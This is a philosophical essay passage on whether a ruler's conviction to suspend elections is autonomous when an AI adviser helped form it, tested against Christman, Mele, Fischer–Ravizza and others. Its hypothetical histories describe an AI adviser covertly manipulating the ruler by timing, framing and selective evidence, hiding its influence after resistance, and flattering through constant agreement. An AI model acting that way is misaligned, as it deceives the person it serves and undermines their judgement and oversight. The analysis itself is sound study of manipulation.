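The earlier ruler has so far seemed the one worth protecting, but suppose a ruler takes office despising an ethnic minority. An adviser could help the ruler learn better by correcting false beliefs about crime and arranging meetings with people from that minority. The ruler rates changing at 2 before the reform and 9 after it, and rates not changing at 6 both times.

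Requiring both to approve blocks this change, just as it blocked the turn against elections, and the minority suffers as a result. Letting the earlier ruler decide blocks it too, and so does adding the scores. Letting the later ruler decide allows the bigot to learn, but it also allows the adviser in D to succeed. The scores are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the scores can permit one change and forbid the other.

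Kanwal and Tran concede a similar point about their own framework. They think a baseline in which the AI doesn't intervene is appropriate for limiting manipulation but insufficient when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence.

The reformed ruler is right and the bigot is wrong, but that doesn't settle whose conviction it is. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy here depends on how the change came about, much as a government's legitimacy depends on how it came to power, whatever one thinks of its policies.

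Ammann suggests starting with how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A bigot who agrees to the meetings and can walk out of them does well on this measure. The ruler in History D does badly, never having known there was anything to stop. History C is harder to place, because the adviser only followed the ruler's lead, yet the ruler did not know that the adviser's agreement was having any effect.

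### Preferences about how one changes

Another way to separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones is to ask the person beforehand. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) use "meta-preference" for a preference about one's own present or future preferences, much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. They also describe "preference-change preferences", which concern how one's preferences form. On one account they discuss, learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable ways to change, but subliminal techniques aren't, because people can't properly understand why they have a preference if they were unaware of the process that caused it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express preference-change preferences only indirectly, since its reward functions don't score the change from one set of preferences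 to another.

A person who approves of a method can thereby authorise a change whose outcome they would dislike in advance. The bigoted ruler may score the reformed outlook at 2 and still want to change course when the evidence points the other way. That ruler has accepted the meetings and the corrected statistics, but not the conclusion they lead to. The ruler in history A would have hated the conclusion three years earlier but might well have agreed to the way of reaching it. Few rulers would have agreed in advance to the selection in B or the timing in D. Asking about method therefore distinguishes A from D, which endorsement at the time of signing could not do. It does not help with a bigot who also refuses to hear any evidence.

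In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) apply the idea to the software that selects what people see online. If such a system could foresee how a recommendation would change someone's preferences, it could first ask whether they were comfortable with the change, much as film classifications warn viewers before a film starts. Ashton and Franklin also note that the system could get around this check by first changing the person's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences), because the person would then permit the other changes.

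In history E, the ruler asked for the firmer conviction, so permission isn't in doubt, and the later ruler is glad of it. If the earlier and later rulers both score the firmer conviction above the wavering one, all four rules allow the change. But the ruler asked because they feared wavering, and E doesn't specify where that fear came from. If the adviser had spent the previous year describing indecisive leaders who failed, it would have helped to produce the request as well as the conviction.

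Even if the fear was entirely the ruler's own, the ruler would have wavered without the adviser's help and gone back to supporting elections, and nobody consulted that doubting ruler. ParetoUD counts every state the person could reach, so it gives the doubting ruler a veto. That is too strict as a general rule, because it would also stop a smoker from asking for help with staying off cigarettes. But a ruler's doubts about suspending elections may be good evidence about whether to suspend them, whereas a smoker's cravings are poor evidence about whether to smoke. The ruler's permission would also mean more if the ruler could later withdraw it, but a ruler whose doubts have gone will see no reason to withdraw it.

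In History F, neither the earlier nor the later self can give an independent answer, because even the adult ruler's views about proper ways of changing one's mind came from the AI's lessons. One could ask instead what the ruler would have valued without the AI, but that question needs a baseline, and a child whom nobody teaches isn't a sensible one. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. That is more reasonable, but somebody has to choose the tutor. A liberal schoolteacher and an army colonel would have raised rulers with different values, and each ruler might well have approved of their own upbringing.

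## History: how was the conviction formed?

A bigot who learns better and a democrat worn down by an adviser can rate their own changes of mind identically. To tell the two cases apart, one has to look at how each change happened, as historical accounts do. Philosophers who hold such accounts still disagree about which ways of forming a conviction are wrong.

### What the person would have resisted

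Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the fact that nobody is self-made, so outside influence alone can't make a value someone else's. Coherence doesn't guarantee that a person's values are their own either, because brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, and the victim might build a whole life around them. Hypnosis changes what people want without stopping them from acting on it, so the problem isn't a lack of freedom in the usual sense.

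Christman proposed three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- they did not resist its development when they attended to that process, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it;
- their lack of resistance was not, or would not have been, due to factors that inhibit self-reflection;
- the self-reflection involved is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

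The word "would" matters because people rarely watch their own desires form. The conditions on reflection exclude cases like hypnosis, where a person fails to resist only because something has stopped them from thinking about what is happening. Minimal rationality requires only that a person's beliefs not plainly contradict one another and that their preferences not run in a circle. Christman does not require objectively good reasons, because a person's autonomy would then no longer depend on their own judgements.

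Christman admitted two remaining difficulties in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993). What someone would have done can depend on irrelevant accidents. People may also feel differently about a trait than about how they acquired it. Someone might love being able to play the piano but hate their crotchety old teacher's methods. A pupil who fought every lesson arguably resisted the process, so under the 1991 conditions the adult's love of the piano might not be their own, which seems wrong.

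Christman's 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*, gives a better account of the pupil's case. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) lists the book's five conditions. Two concern competence: the person can form effective intentions based on the value, and can reflect critically on it. The other three concern what would happen if the person reflected on the value at length, in a variety of conditions, knowing how they had come to hold it. Nothing may distort this reflection, and it must not leave them alienated from the value. Being alienated would mean feeling and judging that the value had no place in an acceptable story of their own life.

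Christman's earlier essay, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, describes alienation as feeling constricted by a trait, as if by an outside force, and wanting to be rid of it. His example is a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow the cause on finding this out, her autonomy is in doubt. Someone who thinks their upbringing was too strict but accepts how they turned out is not alienated, and neither is the pianist. According to a review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christman doesn't require people to be able to give up every commitment, because he thinks some commitments define people so completely that this would be unrealistic.

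The two versions differ in who judges the conviction's history. The 1991 version depends on whether the ruler would have resisted while the conviction was forming, and for much of that time the ruler still believed in elections. In the 2009 version, the ruler as they are now reviews the history.

### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's best-known case, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented but values many other things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann. When persuasion fails, the dean hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase the ones that compete with them. Neither woman knows about it. Afterwards Beth is devoted to her work,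 and when she reflects on her new life she approves of it just as Ann approves of hers.

No test of the two women's present attitudes can tell them apart, but most people think that only Ann's values are her own. Frankfurt would accept that both women's values are their own, and *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012) argues that philosophers who add conditions about how a person's values were formed have not yet discredited views like his.

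Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for control over her own mental life. These include the abilities to assess and revise her values rationally and to identify with them after informed reflection. According to Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009), Mele thinks a person is compelled to have a value if they acquired it in a way that bypassed these capacities and, as a result, are practically unable to shed it. They are practically unable to shed it if the conditions that would let them do so won't arise by themselves and they can't bring those conditions about.

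There are two exceptions. Bypassing doesn't count if the person arranged it. A person also isn't compelled if other values they hold, or used to hold, would support the new one, unless those values came from bypassing they didn't arrange and they can't shed them.

On Christman's 2009 account, what Beth would think if she found out what the dean's team did helps determine whether her new values are her own. On Mele's account, her reaction doesn't matter, because the team bypassed her judgement and even sincere gratitude to them wouldn't make the values hers.

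### Sour grapes and covert influence

A preference can also form in the wrong way without manipulation. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) begins with Jon Elster's discussion of the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning that the fox has, without realising it, stopped wanting the grapes because they were out of reach. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people knowingly train themselves to want what they can have, and which he thinks is compatible with autonomy.

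The difference is hard to state exactly. Most preferences form unconsciously, so the fact that the fox's change was unconscious can't alone explain it. People don't usually decide to become hungry, for example, but few people think hunger threatens their autonomy.

Colburn starts from the idea that autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. They can't be doing this if their commitments result from covert influence. An influence is covert if it is hidden from the person and would no longer explain the commitment if they knew about it. In an example Colburn borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people in the audience come out wanting some. They might still want ice cream after learning about the frames, but the explanation would have changed. Either they would have found another reason to want it, or they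 would now regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox in the fable can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once it knows that it believes this only because it can't reach them.

Colburn proposes freedom from covert influence as a necessary condition of independence, and leaves open whether anything else can undermine it.

### The tests applied

The table shows whether the ruler's conviction counts as the ruler's own on each test.

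| History | Would not have resisted (1991) | Would not be alienated (2009) | No bypassing | No covert influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: balanced evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: selective truths | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Not if the ruler thought the selection was fair |
| C: constant agreement | Depends on the ruler | Probably | Yes | No |
| D: framing and timing | No | Not if the review is sound | Not if the ruler can't shed it | No |
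| E: requested firmness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F: lifelong tutoring | Depends on the lessons | Depends on the lessons | Probably | Depends on the lessons |

The ruler in D did resist at first, bristling when the adviser raised the subject, and the adviser responded by making its influence harder to notice. The influence was also covert, because the ruler couldn't sincerely explain the conviction by saying "I believe this because it kept coming up on bad days". Bypassing is less clear than in Beth's case, because the ruler did think about elections during those conversations, but the adviser relied on the moments when the ruler was thinking least well. On Mele's account, the conviction is compelled only if the ruler also can't shed it now, so it isn't compelled if reading a log of the conversations would be enough to dislodge it.

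In history B, the adviser described the elections that ended in riots and left out the quiet ones. If the ruler had noticed this at the time, while still committed to elections, they would probably have objected. Today, the ruler might read about the quiet elections and remain convinced. So Christman's two versions give different results here because they depend on the ruler's judgment at different times.

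Nothing bypassed the ruler's judgement in B, since the ruler reasoned throughout, though from a biased sample. Mele's full account deals with poor information separately. He gives a set of conditions that he thinks are together enough for autonomy, and one is that a person's beliefs allow informed deliberation. The ruler in B doesn't meet that condition, despite not being compelled. Whether the influence was covert depends on what the ruler thought the adviser was doing. If the ruler knew that the adviser was arguing one side, as a jury knows a defence lawyer is, and found the riots persuasive anyway, the influence wasn't covert. If the ruler was persuaded because the examples seemed representative, the selection could work only while the ruler didn't know about it.

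The accounts disagree most about History C. The adviser never introduced an idea of its own, and the original grumble was the ruler's. The ruler therefore already had an attitude that would support the conviction, so Mele's exception seems to apply and the ruler is unlikely to feel alienated from the conviction. But someone's agreement is evidence only if they might have disagreed. This adviser would have agreed just as readily with the opposite view, and a ruler who knew that could no longer draw confidence from its agreement. So the influence was covert, even though the adviser wasn't aiming at any particular conviction. Under the 1991 conditions, the result depends on the ruler's character. A modest ruler who noticed the pattern would have resisted it, while a vain one might have enjoyed it, although someone who half-suspects flattery and prefers not to look may be deceiving themselves.

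In F, an AI tutor can't bypass a small child's capacity for critical reflection, because the child doesn't have one yet. Mele has more recently asked a related question, how an ordinary child first becomes morally responsible, and compares children with "instant agents", imaginary beings who come into existence fully formed. Later lessons could still distort the child's reflection, which Christman thinks happens when an education severely limits a person's opportunities to raise questions and reach fairly independent conclusions. Buss and Westlund similarly explain, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, why someone educated by indoctrination, and so unable to question their own attitudes, would seem to be governed by their "programmers". The verdict on F therefore depends on details that the history leaves open, such as whether the child could ask why and whether they met people who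 disagreed with the tutor.

### Keeping a conviction

All the accounts favour the ruler in E, who asked for a firmer conviction. Christman argues in *Autonomy and Personal History* that, for any supposedly bad way of forming choices, we can imagine a person who autonomously wants their choices to be formed that way and who governs themselves by using it. Colburn notes that someone who fails to change their own character might knowingly put themselves in the hands of a master of covert persuasion.

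But a person can acquire a desire autonomously and later lose control of it. Weimer discusses Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides, after careful reflection, to become addicted to heroin in order to study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but can't get rid of the desire. Mele says she developed it autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. Weimer adds a second addict, who has the willpower to stop but is so absorbed in the drug that she never properly considers whether she should. The ruler in E is closer to this second addict, having asked the adviser to remove the doubts that might have prompted the ruler to reconsider.

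The same can happen to a conviction that was formed well. In *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues discuss Pat, a seventy-year-old who has believed since he was young that children flourish only if their parents are married. He formed this belief in an unobjectionable way. His son's children are flourishing even though their parents are unmarried, but Pat can't reconsider. A ruler who suspended elections after a scrupulous review of the evidence could likewise be unable to reconsider ten years later. So a good history isn't enough, though history may still be relevant.

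### Whose standards does the review use?

If someone tells Beth what the dean did, she may well conclude that it was the best thing that ever happened to her, because she now has Ann's values. Weimer objects to Christman's later account on these grounds. A person's response to the imagined review depends on the mind they have now, so the review will have trouble telling psychological twins apart. A manipulator can make the new values so central to someone's identity that the person judges everything else by them and rarely examines them. So the ruler in D might read a log of the adviser's timing and not be troubled by it.

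Christman tries to exclude such cases by ruling out any influence that guarantees how the reflection will end. His examples are intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, and the kind of restricted education described above. The ruler in D suffers from none of these, and can concentrate and consider alternatives. But the ruler now weighs order against the right to vote differently. If such a change doesn't count as a distortion, D can pass Christman's test. If it does, the evidence in A may also have distorted the ruler's reflection.

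Quante finds a related difficulty with imagined reflection. Reflection that uses the person's own standards can miss alienation where it would be appropriate, while reflection that uses general standards of what a sensible person would think is no longer clearly about that person. People can also misjudge themselves without any adviser's influence. Christman mentions the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who, though married to someone else, is in love with his cousin and persuades himself that he feels only a friend's concern for her.

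An actual review would be more informative than an imagined one. The ruler could spend several weeks away from the adviser, read the full log and the cases it left out, and answer questions from someone who had never used the system. They could do this in a quiet month as well as during a crisis, so that the result depended less on timing. If the ruler gave up the conviction, that would be strong evidence against the adviser, while keeping it would be weaker evidence in the adviser's favour, because a very thoroughly manipulated ruler would keep it too.

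The 1991 version is the better test for the ruler in D because it relies on how the earlier ruler would have reacted, and speeches, letters and old colleagues can provide evidence of that. It is less suitable for the piano pupil, and in F there is no earlier ruler to consult.

Quante proposes that we stop looking for a complete list of conditions, presume that adults are autonomous, and investigate only when there is a specific reason for doubt. Like Frankfurt's test, this would let sincere converts count as autonomous. A log showing that the adviser chose the ruler's bad days to bring up elections would be such a reason, if anyone outside the conversation could see it.

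### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, best known from *Living Without Free Will* (2001), challenges the intuition that an adviser steering a ruler towards a conclusion is worse than a drought or a riot that has the same effect. The argument is about whether people deserve blame, but Pereboom's wider view also bears on autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that view holds that mind control merely draws attention to something that is true whenever causes beyond our control determine our motives.

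In each case a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. Plum endorses his motive, acts in character, and would have held back if he had had certain strong reasons to. He therefore meets the usual conditions of compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do. These include Frankfurt's conditions and the reasons-responsiveness that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require. In the later version of the argument, the cases differ as follows:

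- Just before Plum thinks about what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish.
- Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
- Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to prevent it.
- Plum had an ordinary upbringing, in a world where past events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

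Pereboom thinks Plum plainly isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He finds no difference between one case and the next that would make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either. In all four cases, causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does, and Pereboom thinks this best explains why Plum isn't to blame.

Michael McKenna challenges the argument at the button case, in what he calls a hard-line reply. If the cases are alike in every way that matters, one can just as well start from the ordinary Plum. It is far from obvious that he is not responsible, so it isn't obvious that the Plum under the button is not responsible either, however strange that seems at first. Applied to the ruler, this reply implies that D may be no worse than A, as Frankfurt would say.

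Soft-line replies accept that Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button, and look for a difference between that case and ordinary life. One proposed difference is that such direct interference stops Plum from acting as a continuing agent. Another is that the button bypasses capacities he already has. The second answer has trouble with the case in which neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life, when he has no capacities to bypass. Mele himself devised an even purer example, in which a goddess who can predict the future assembles a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it will perform a certain act thirty years later, and never interferes with him again. A tutor who chose every lesson in F with the decree in mind would be doing something similar.

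Sripada points out in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that compatibilists and incompatibilists mostly agree that manipulated people seem unfree. They disagree about why. Incompatibilists say manipulated people lack ultimate control, while many compatibilists say manipulation damages their psychological capacities. Neither explanation separates D very well from the other histories. The ruler also lacks ultimate control in A if determinism is true, and the adviser in D left the ruler's general ability to think largely intact.

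A better reason to treat a shaper with aims differently may be that the outcome depends less on the ruler's own responses than it would with an ordinary cause. Bad news might turn a ruler against elections, but it doesn't change to suit a ruler who reacts calmly. The adviser in D tried again on another day, in other words, and would have found some route to the same conviction for a wide range of responses the ruler might have given. Good teachers also keep looking for new ways to explain long division, so persistence alone isn't the problem. But a good teacher would abandon the lesson on discovering that the method was wrong, and nothing in D suggests that the adviser would have stopped if the case for elections had turned out to be stronger.

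### Manipulation without intention

It is unclear whether an AI adviser has aims in the sense that the dean does. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that this uncertainty makes it hard to call the influence of social media algorithms manipulation. On Robert Noggle's account, manipulators try to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from standards that the manipulators themselves think are right. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as the vice of steering others too much, or towards the wrong ends. Both accounts require some intention, though for Baron it may be subconscious.

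Graff considers who might have that intention. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its members, and companies control their public statements too carefully for the statements to be good evidence of intent. Employees may together produce a result that none of them foresaw. The claim that an algorithm intends anything is highly controversial. An adviser that plans its conversations and tracks what works is a more plausible candidate than software that ranks posts. But it would be awkward if philosophers had to settle the question before anyone could assess what happened to the ruler.

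Graff discusses a proposal by Jessica Pepp and her co-authors that does not require manipulation to be intentional. Influence is manipulation, they propose, only if its tendency to have a certain effect helps to explain why it occurs. Graff imagines a social media site that shows a woman photographs of her friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her evenings at home, and then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets. The algorithm has learned that this sequence works on people like her. A friend who happened to invite her to the concert at the same moment might have the same effect, but that effect wouldn't explain why the friend invited her.

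On this proposal, the adviser in D manipulates the ruler if it brings up elections on bad days because this changes the ruler's mind. The adviser in C probably doesn't manipulate the ruler. If it agrees with people because its training rewarded responses they liked, the hardening of the ruler's opinion is a by-product of its tendency to please. The adviser in B may or may not be manipulating the ruler, depending on why it leaves out the quiet elections.

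Graff thinks this is a step in the right direction, but that it is often impossible to explain why a complex neural network produced a particular output. Graff's alternative, the "autonomy risk view", is that influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. The wrong is a kind of negligence. If a housing company neglects a building and it collapses on the tenants, the company is at fault whatever it intended. Exposing people to asbestos is wrong even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular cancer. The makers of the adviser in C would be at fault if they could have foreseen that its constant agreement would entrench people's opinions, and could have trained it differently.

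Graff's view avoids the puzzle about intention, but it concerns whether the makers wronged the ruler by creating the risk, not whether this ruler's conviction is their own. Nobody wronged the fox, yet on Colburn's account its preference isn't autonomous. So one can judge the conviction in C without first deciding whether the adviser is a manipulator.

Some political philosophers think that both questions focus too much on individuals. Targeted advertising seldom has much effect on any one person, but moving a large group by a percentage point can decide an election. Whoever runs the system therefore has power over the population, even if hardly anyone in it has a serious personal complaint. The effect on an individual matters far more where one person rules, because changing that person's mind can be enough. But the argument about power still applies if ministers, generals and newspaper editors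 consult the same adviser as the ruler. The company that trains the adviser would then have influence across the whole government, even if no conversation involved manipulation, and it might be the only party able to measure that influence.

### Tutors and favourites

The historical tests apply equally to human advisers, who have long flattered and steered rulers, with mixed success. Seneca tutored the young Nero, who later ordered his death. George Villiers, Duke of Buckingham, kept the favour of both James I and Charles I. When the House of Commons impeached him in 1626, Charles dissolved Parliament to protect him.

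Buckingham's enemies could see who he was and what he wanted. Any ruler can discount the advice of a duke who is after land or office. An AI adviser's slant may come from its training without anyone having intended it, so the ruler may not see any interest to correct for. This makes covert influence more likely, but not worse than a duke's when it happens.

A favourite also has rivals, who have an incentive to tell the ruler what the favourite left out. In history A, the officials who disagree serve a similar purpose. They would be less useful if they had prepared for the meeting by asking the same adviser as the ruler.

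Graff argues that social media algorithms target individual weaknesses in a way that everyday interactions do not. Courtiers are a partial exception, since much of their job was studying the ruler's moods. But courtiers relied on memory and a limited number of audiences, and they had tempers and ambitions of their own. An AI adviser could draw on every conversation from the past three years and adjust its wording each time. The difference is one of degree, but it could be large.

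The AI is easier to check than a favourite in one respect. A favourite's private remarks usually left no record, but the system could keep a complete log of what the AI said and when. Investigators could then compare its advice on good days and bad days, or put the ruler's questions to it again with the opposite opinion attached and see whether it still agreed. But the ruler would have to allow this, and the ruler in D has no reason to think anything is wrong.

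## Reasons: could the ruler still be argued out of it?

If nobody kept a log of the adviser's conversations, or the ruler won't release it, people can still argue with the ruler and see how the ruler responds. On a reasons-responsive account, that response is better evidence than the log, because a conviction that no argument could change would not be an exercise of self-government, however it began.

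### Reasons and reasoning

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buss and Westlund distinguish responsiveness to reasons from responsiveness to one's own reasoning. Susan Wolf, Dana Nelkin, and Fischer and Ravizza hold that people must be able to recognise the reasons that actually bear on their choice. Christman and Mele have a weaker requirement, that people can work out what follows from their own beliefs and desires and adjust their motives to fit. Someone can meet it while being badly wrong about what they have reason to do. The ruler in history B, who has heard only about elections that ended in riots, may reason flawlessly from that sample. That leaves open whether hearing about the quiet elections would make any difference to the ruler.

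It isn't obvious why someone out of touch with the reasons fails to govern themselves, rather than governing themselves badly. Buss and Westlund suggest two explanations. The first is that doing something very poorly can amount to not doing it at all. This seems too harsh, since plenty of people ruin their lives through their own decisions. The second is more persuasive. Most people want to do what they have good reason to do, so if they unknowingly act against those reasons, there is a sense in which they never authorised what they are doing. A ruler who suspends elections to keep the country safe hasn't, in this sense, authorised the suspension if it makes the country more dangerous.

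Wolf's version, from *Freedom within Reason* (1990), is the most demanding about values. Wolf thinks responsibility requires the ability "to do the right thing for the right reasons", as Fischer and Ravizza (1992) explain in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, a review of the book. Wolf's best-known example, JoJo, is close to history F. JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator, absorbs his father's values and grows up to behave just as cruelly. He fully endorses those values, so he passes Frankfurt's test, but Wolf thinks he is not responsible for acting on them because his upbringing left him unable to see that they are wrong. Wolf takes this judgment to be most people's natural reaction, but Faraci and Shoemaker report experimental data that count against this in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*.

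Wolf also holds that a person who does the right thing for the right reasons is responsible even if they couldn't have done otherwise, but a person who does wrong is to blame only if they could have done right. Suppose one adviser has made a ruler unable to consider suspending elections, and another has made a ruler unable to consider holding them. If holding elections is right, the ruler who holds them deserves credit, but the ruler who suspends them isn't to blame. Fischer and Ravizza reject this asymmetry, arguing that a fuller set of examples shows it to be false. Wolf does allow that reason often leaves more than one right course open, so in a real emergency, two rulers could respond to the same reasons and reach different decisions.

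### Moderate responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza's own account, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), is about moral responsibility, but Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, treat it as an account of autonomy too. The account starts with the "mechanism" that produced the decision. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, says this means roughly the "way" the decision came about, for example through ordinary deliberation rather than hypnosis. The test is to keep the mechanism fixed, imagine different reasons for acting otherwise, and consider what the person would then think and do. The mechanism is "moderately responsive" if it meets a strict requirement about recognising reasons and a lenient one about acting on them.

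A person's recognition of reasons has to follow a pattern that an outsider who knew their beliefs and values could understand. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, explain this with the price of a football ticket. Eric thinks a price of $1,000 is a reason not to buy one. If he wouldn't also see $1,001 or $2,000 as a reason, he hasn't grasped why the price matters.

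Acting on reasons requires no such pattern, only that the person would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible scenario. Coates and Swenson describe Marcia, who is depressed and fails to collect a friend from the airport, though she knows she promised to. She would have left her flat for a million dollars, or if it were on fire, so she meets the requirement. The philosopher Michael McKenna thinks one scenario is too few. The ruler's case supports McKenna, because almost any ruler would meet the requirement by restoring elections if the army surrounded the palace and demanded them.

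Coates and Swenson think a person is more responsible the less the world would have to differ for that person to act on a sufficient reason. A ruler who would change course after reading one good report is far more responsive to reasons than one who would do so only at gunpoint.

Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the person's own. Fischer mentions *The Manchurian Candidate*, the thriller about a brainwashed assassin, to show why. Someone could install a perfectly responsive way of reasoning in another person by secret brain stimulation, and the reasoning still wouldn't belong to that person.

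### Four reasons, two messengers

This account suggests a practical test. Suppose that the ruler has always justified the decree by pointing to riots, and that a year has passed. Here are four invented reasons for restoring elections:

- The emergency has ended. Police figures show six months without political violence.
- A trusted official objects. The interior minister, on whom the ruler has relied for twenty years, says the country can now vote safely.
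- The evidence was lopsided. A historian shows that most elections held in similar crises passed off quietly.
- The decree wrongs other people. Citizens whom the government mistreats can no longer vote it out.

The ruler could sensibly hear the minister out and still decide to wait. But the minister's reasons should count for something, and in an intelligible way. If six months of calm counts for something, twelve months should count for more.

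The first three reasons appeal to things the ruler already cares about, so Christman and Mele could accept them as a test of the ruler's reasoning. The fourth could persuade only a ruler who can see that the citizens' complaint matters. Wolf, unlike Christman and Mele, requires the ruler to be able to see this.

Each reason also needs to be tested twice, once presented by the adviser and once by someone else, because the results can differ. Imagine an incurious ruler who reads nothing and avoids ministers, but listens closely to a scrupulous adviser. All four reasons matter to this ruler when the adviser presents them, but none would if a minister did. Another ruler might listen attentively to everyone, but talk the day over each evening with an adviser like the one in history D. A minister's objection would worry this ruler at noon, but no longer after the evening's conversation.

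Whether either ruler passes depends on whether the adviser counts as part of the mechanism. If it does, the test holds the adviser and its habits fixed and changes the facts in the world. If the adviser is an outside source, the test holds only the ruler's own thinking fixed and changes what reaches it.

| Ruler and adviser | Adviser is part of the mechanism | Adviser is an outside source |
|---|---|---|
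| Incurious ruler, scrupulous adviser | Responsive | Not responsive |
| Attentive ruler, steering adviser | Not responsive | Responsive |

Fischer doesn't give a rule for when mechanisms count as the same. He assumes that people have intuitions about clear cases, but a ruler who has consulted an AI most days for three years isn't a clear case.

Fischer thinks people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which requires certain beliefs about their own agency. A ruler who understood how the adviser worked, and accepted having to answer for decisions made with its help, could own the combined mechanism, much as a prime minister owns decisions reached in cabinet. The ruler in D has accepted responsibility for weighing advice, but the decree came from a different process, in which the adviser chose which days to give advice without the ruler knowing. Fischer acknowledges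 that many philosophers dislike making ownership depend on a person's beliefs and says he could drop this condition, but he would then need another way to handle the case of the brainwashed assassin.

The ruler's response to other people's reasons is more informative for judging the ruler. The adviser's influence is in question, and a ruler whom only the adviser can persuade cannot catch the adviser's mistakes. The combined mechanism matters more for predicting what the government will do, because the attentive ruler's openness to argument during the day makes little difference if it ends every night.

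The answer can differ between those two purposes even when the adviser does nothing. Fischer describes a driver who steers a car to the right, unaware that a fault would have sent it right whichever way the driver turned the wheel. Fischer thinks the driver still guides the car. Similarly, an adviser might be ready to persuade the ruler at the first sign of doubt, but the ruler thinks the matter through alone and never shows any. On Fischer's account, the ruler's decision can still be responsive to reasons, because the adviser played no part in it. The minister who hopes to change the ruler's mind would still fail, because the adviser would step in as soon as the ruler began to doubt.

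### The test applied

| History | If the adviser is the messenger | If someone else is the messenger |
|---|---|---|
| A: balanced evidence | The ruler hears the reason and weighs it | The ruler weighs it |
| B: selective truths | The ruler never hears about the quiet elections | The historian may well change the ruler's mind |
| C: constant agreement | The adviser echoes the ruler's first reaction | Depends on the ruler's mood that day |
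| D: framing and timing | The adviser blunts the reason or delays it | May work until the next conversation |
| E: requested firmness | The adviser defends the conviction | Probably fails |
| F: lifelong tutoring | Depends on the lessons | Depends on the lessons |

In History C, the ruler can still change, but the change follows the ruler's temper more than the evidence. If the police figures make the ruler waver, the adviser will agree with the doubts, and the ruler may be a democrat again by the end of the week. If the figures arrive when the ruler is annoyed with the police, the adviser will agree with the annoyance, and the conviction will harden. Such changes don't form the intelligible pattern Fischer and Ravizza require, and they resemble Eric's reaction to the price of his ticket.

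The ruler in E did well on every historical test but is likely to do badly here, because a conviction that never wavers won't change when the emergency ends. This would depend on what exactly the adviser did. It might have steadied the ruler against tiredness and hostile crowds while leaving them open to new figures. But the ruler asked for firmness in general, and someone who begins to doubt will find it hard to tell whether they are losing their nerve or have a good reason to reconsider.

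No ruler would meet this standard perfectly. Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that accounts like this one can idealise people, who have limited memory and can't work out the consequences of every option. It is fairer to compare the ruler with other heads of state, many of whom are hard to persuade.

### Bad beginnings and closed minds

A ruler can pass this test even if the conviction was formed in a bad way. Suppose the adviser in D convinces the ruler, who then stops using it. A year later the minister brings the police figures, and the ruler restores elections. This suggests the conviction was open to reasons all along, even if the adviser produced it by bypassing the ruler's judgement, in Mele's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of compatibilism points out that a manipulator could even give someone the abilities Wolf requires. Responsiveness alone can't deal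 with these cases, which is why Fischer adds ownership and calls responsibility an essentially historical notion.

A ruler who has never used an AI can also fail the test. Suppose the ruler's brother died in a riot outside a polling station, and the ruler has refused ever since to listen to any argument for elections. Nobody manipulated this ruler, yet none of the four reasons would change the ruler's mind, whoever presented them.

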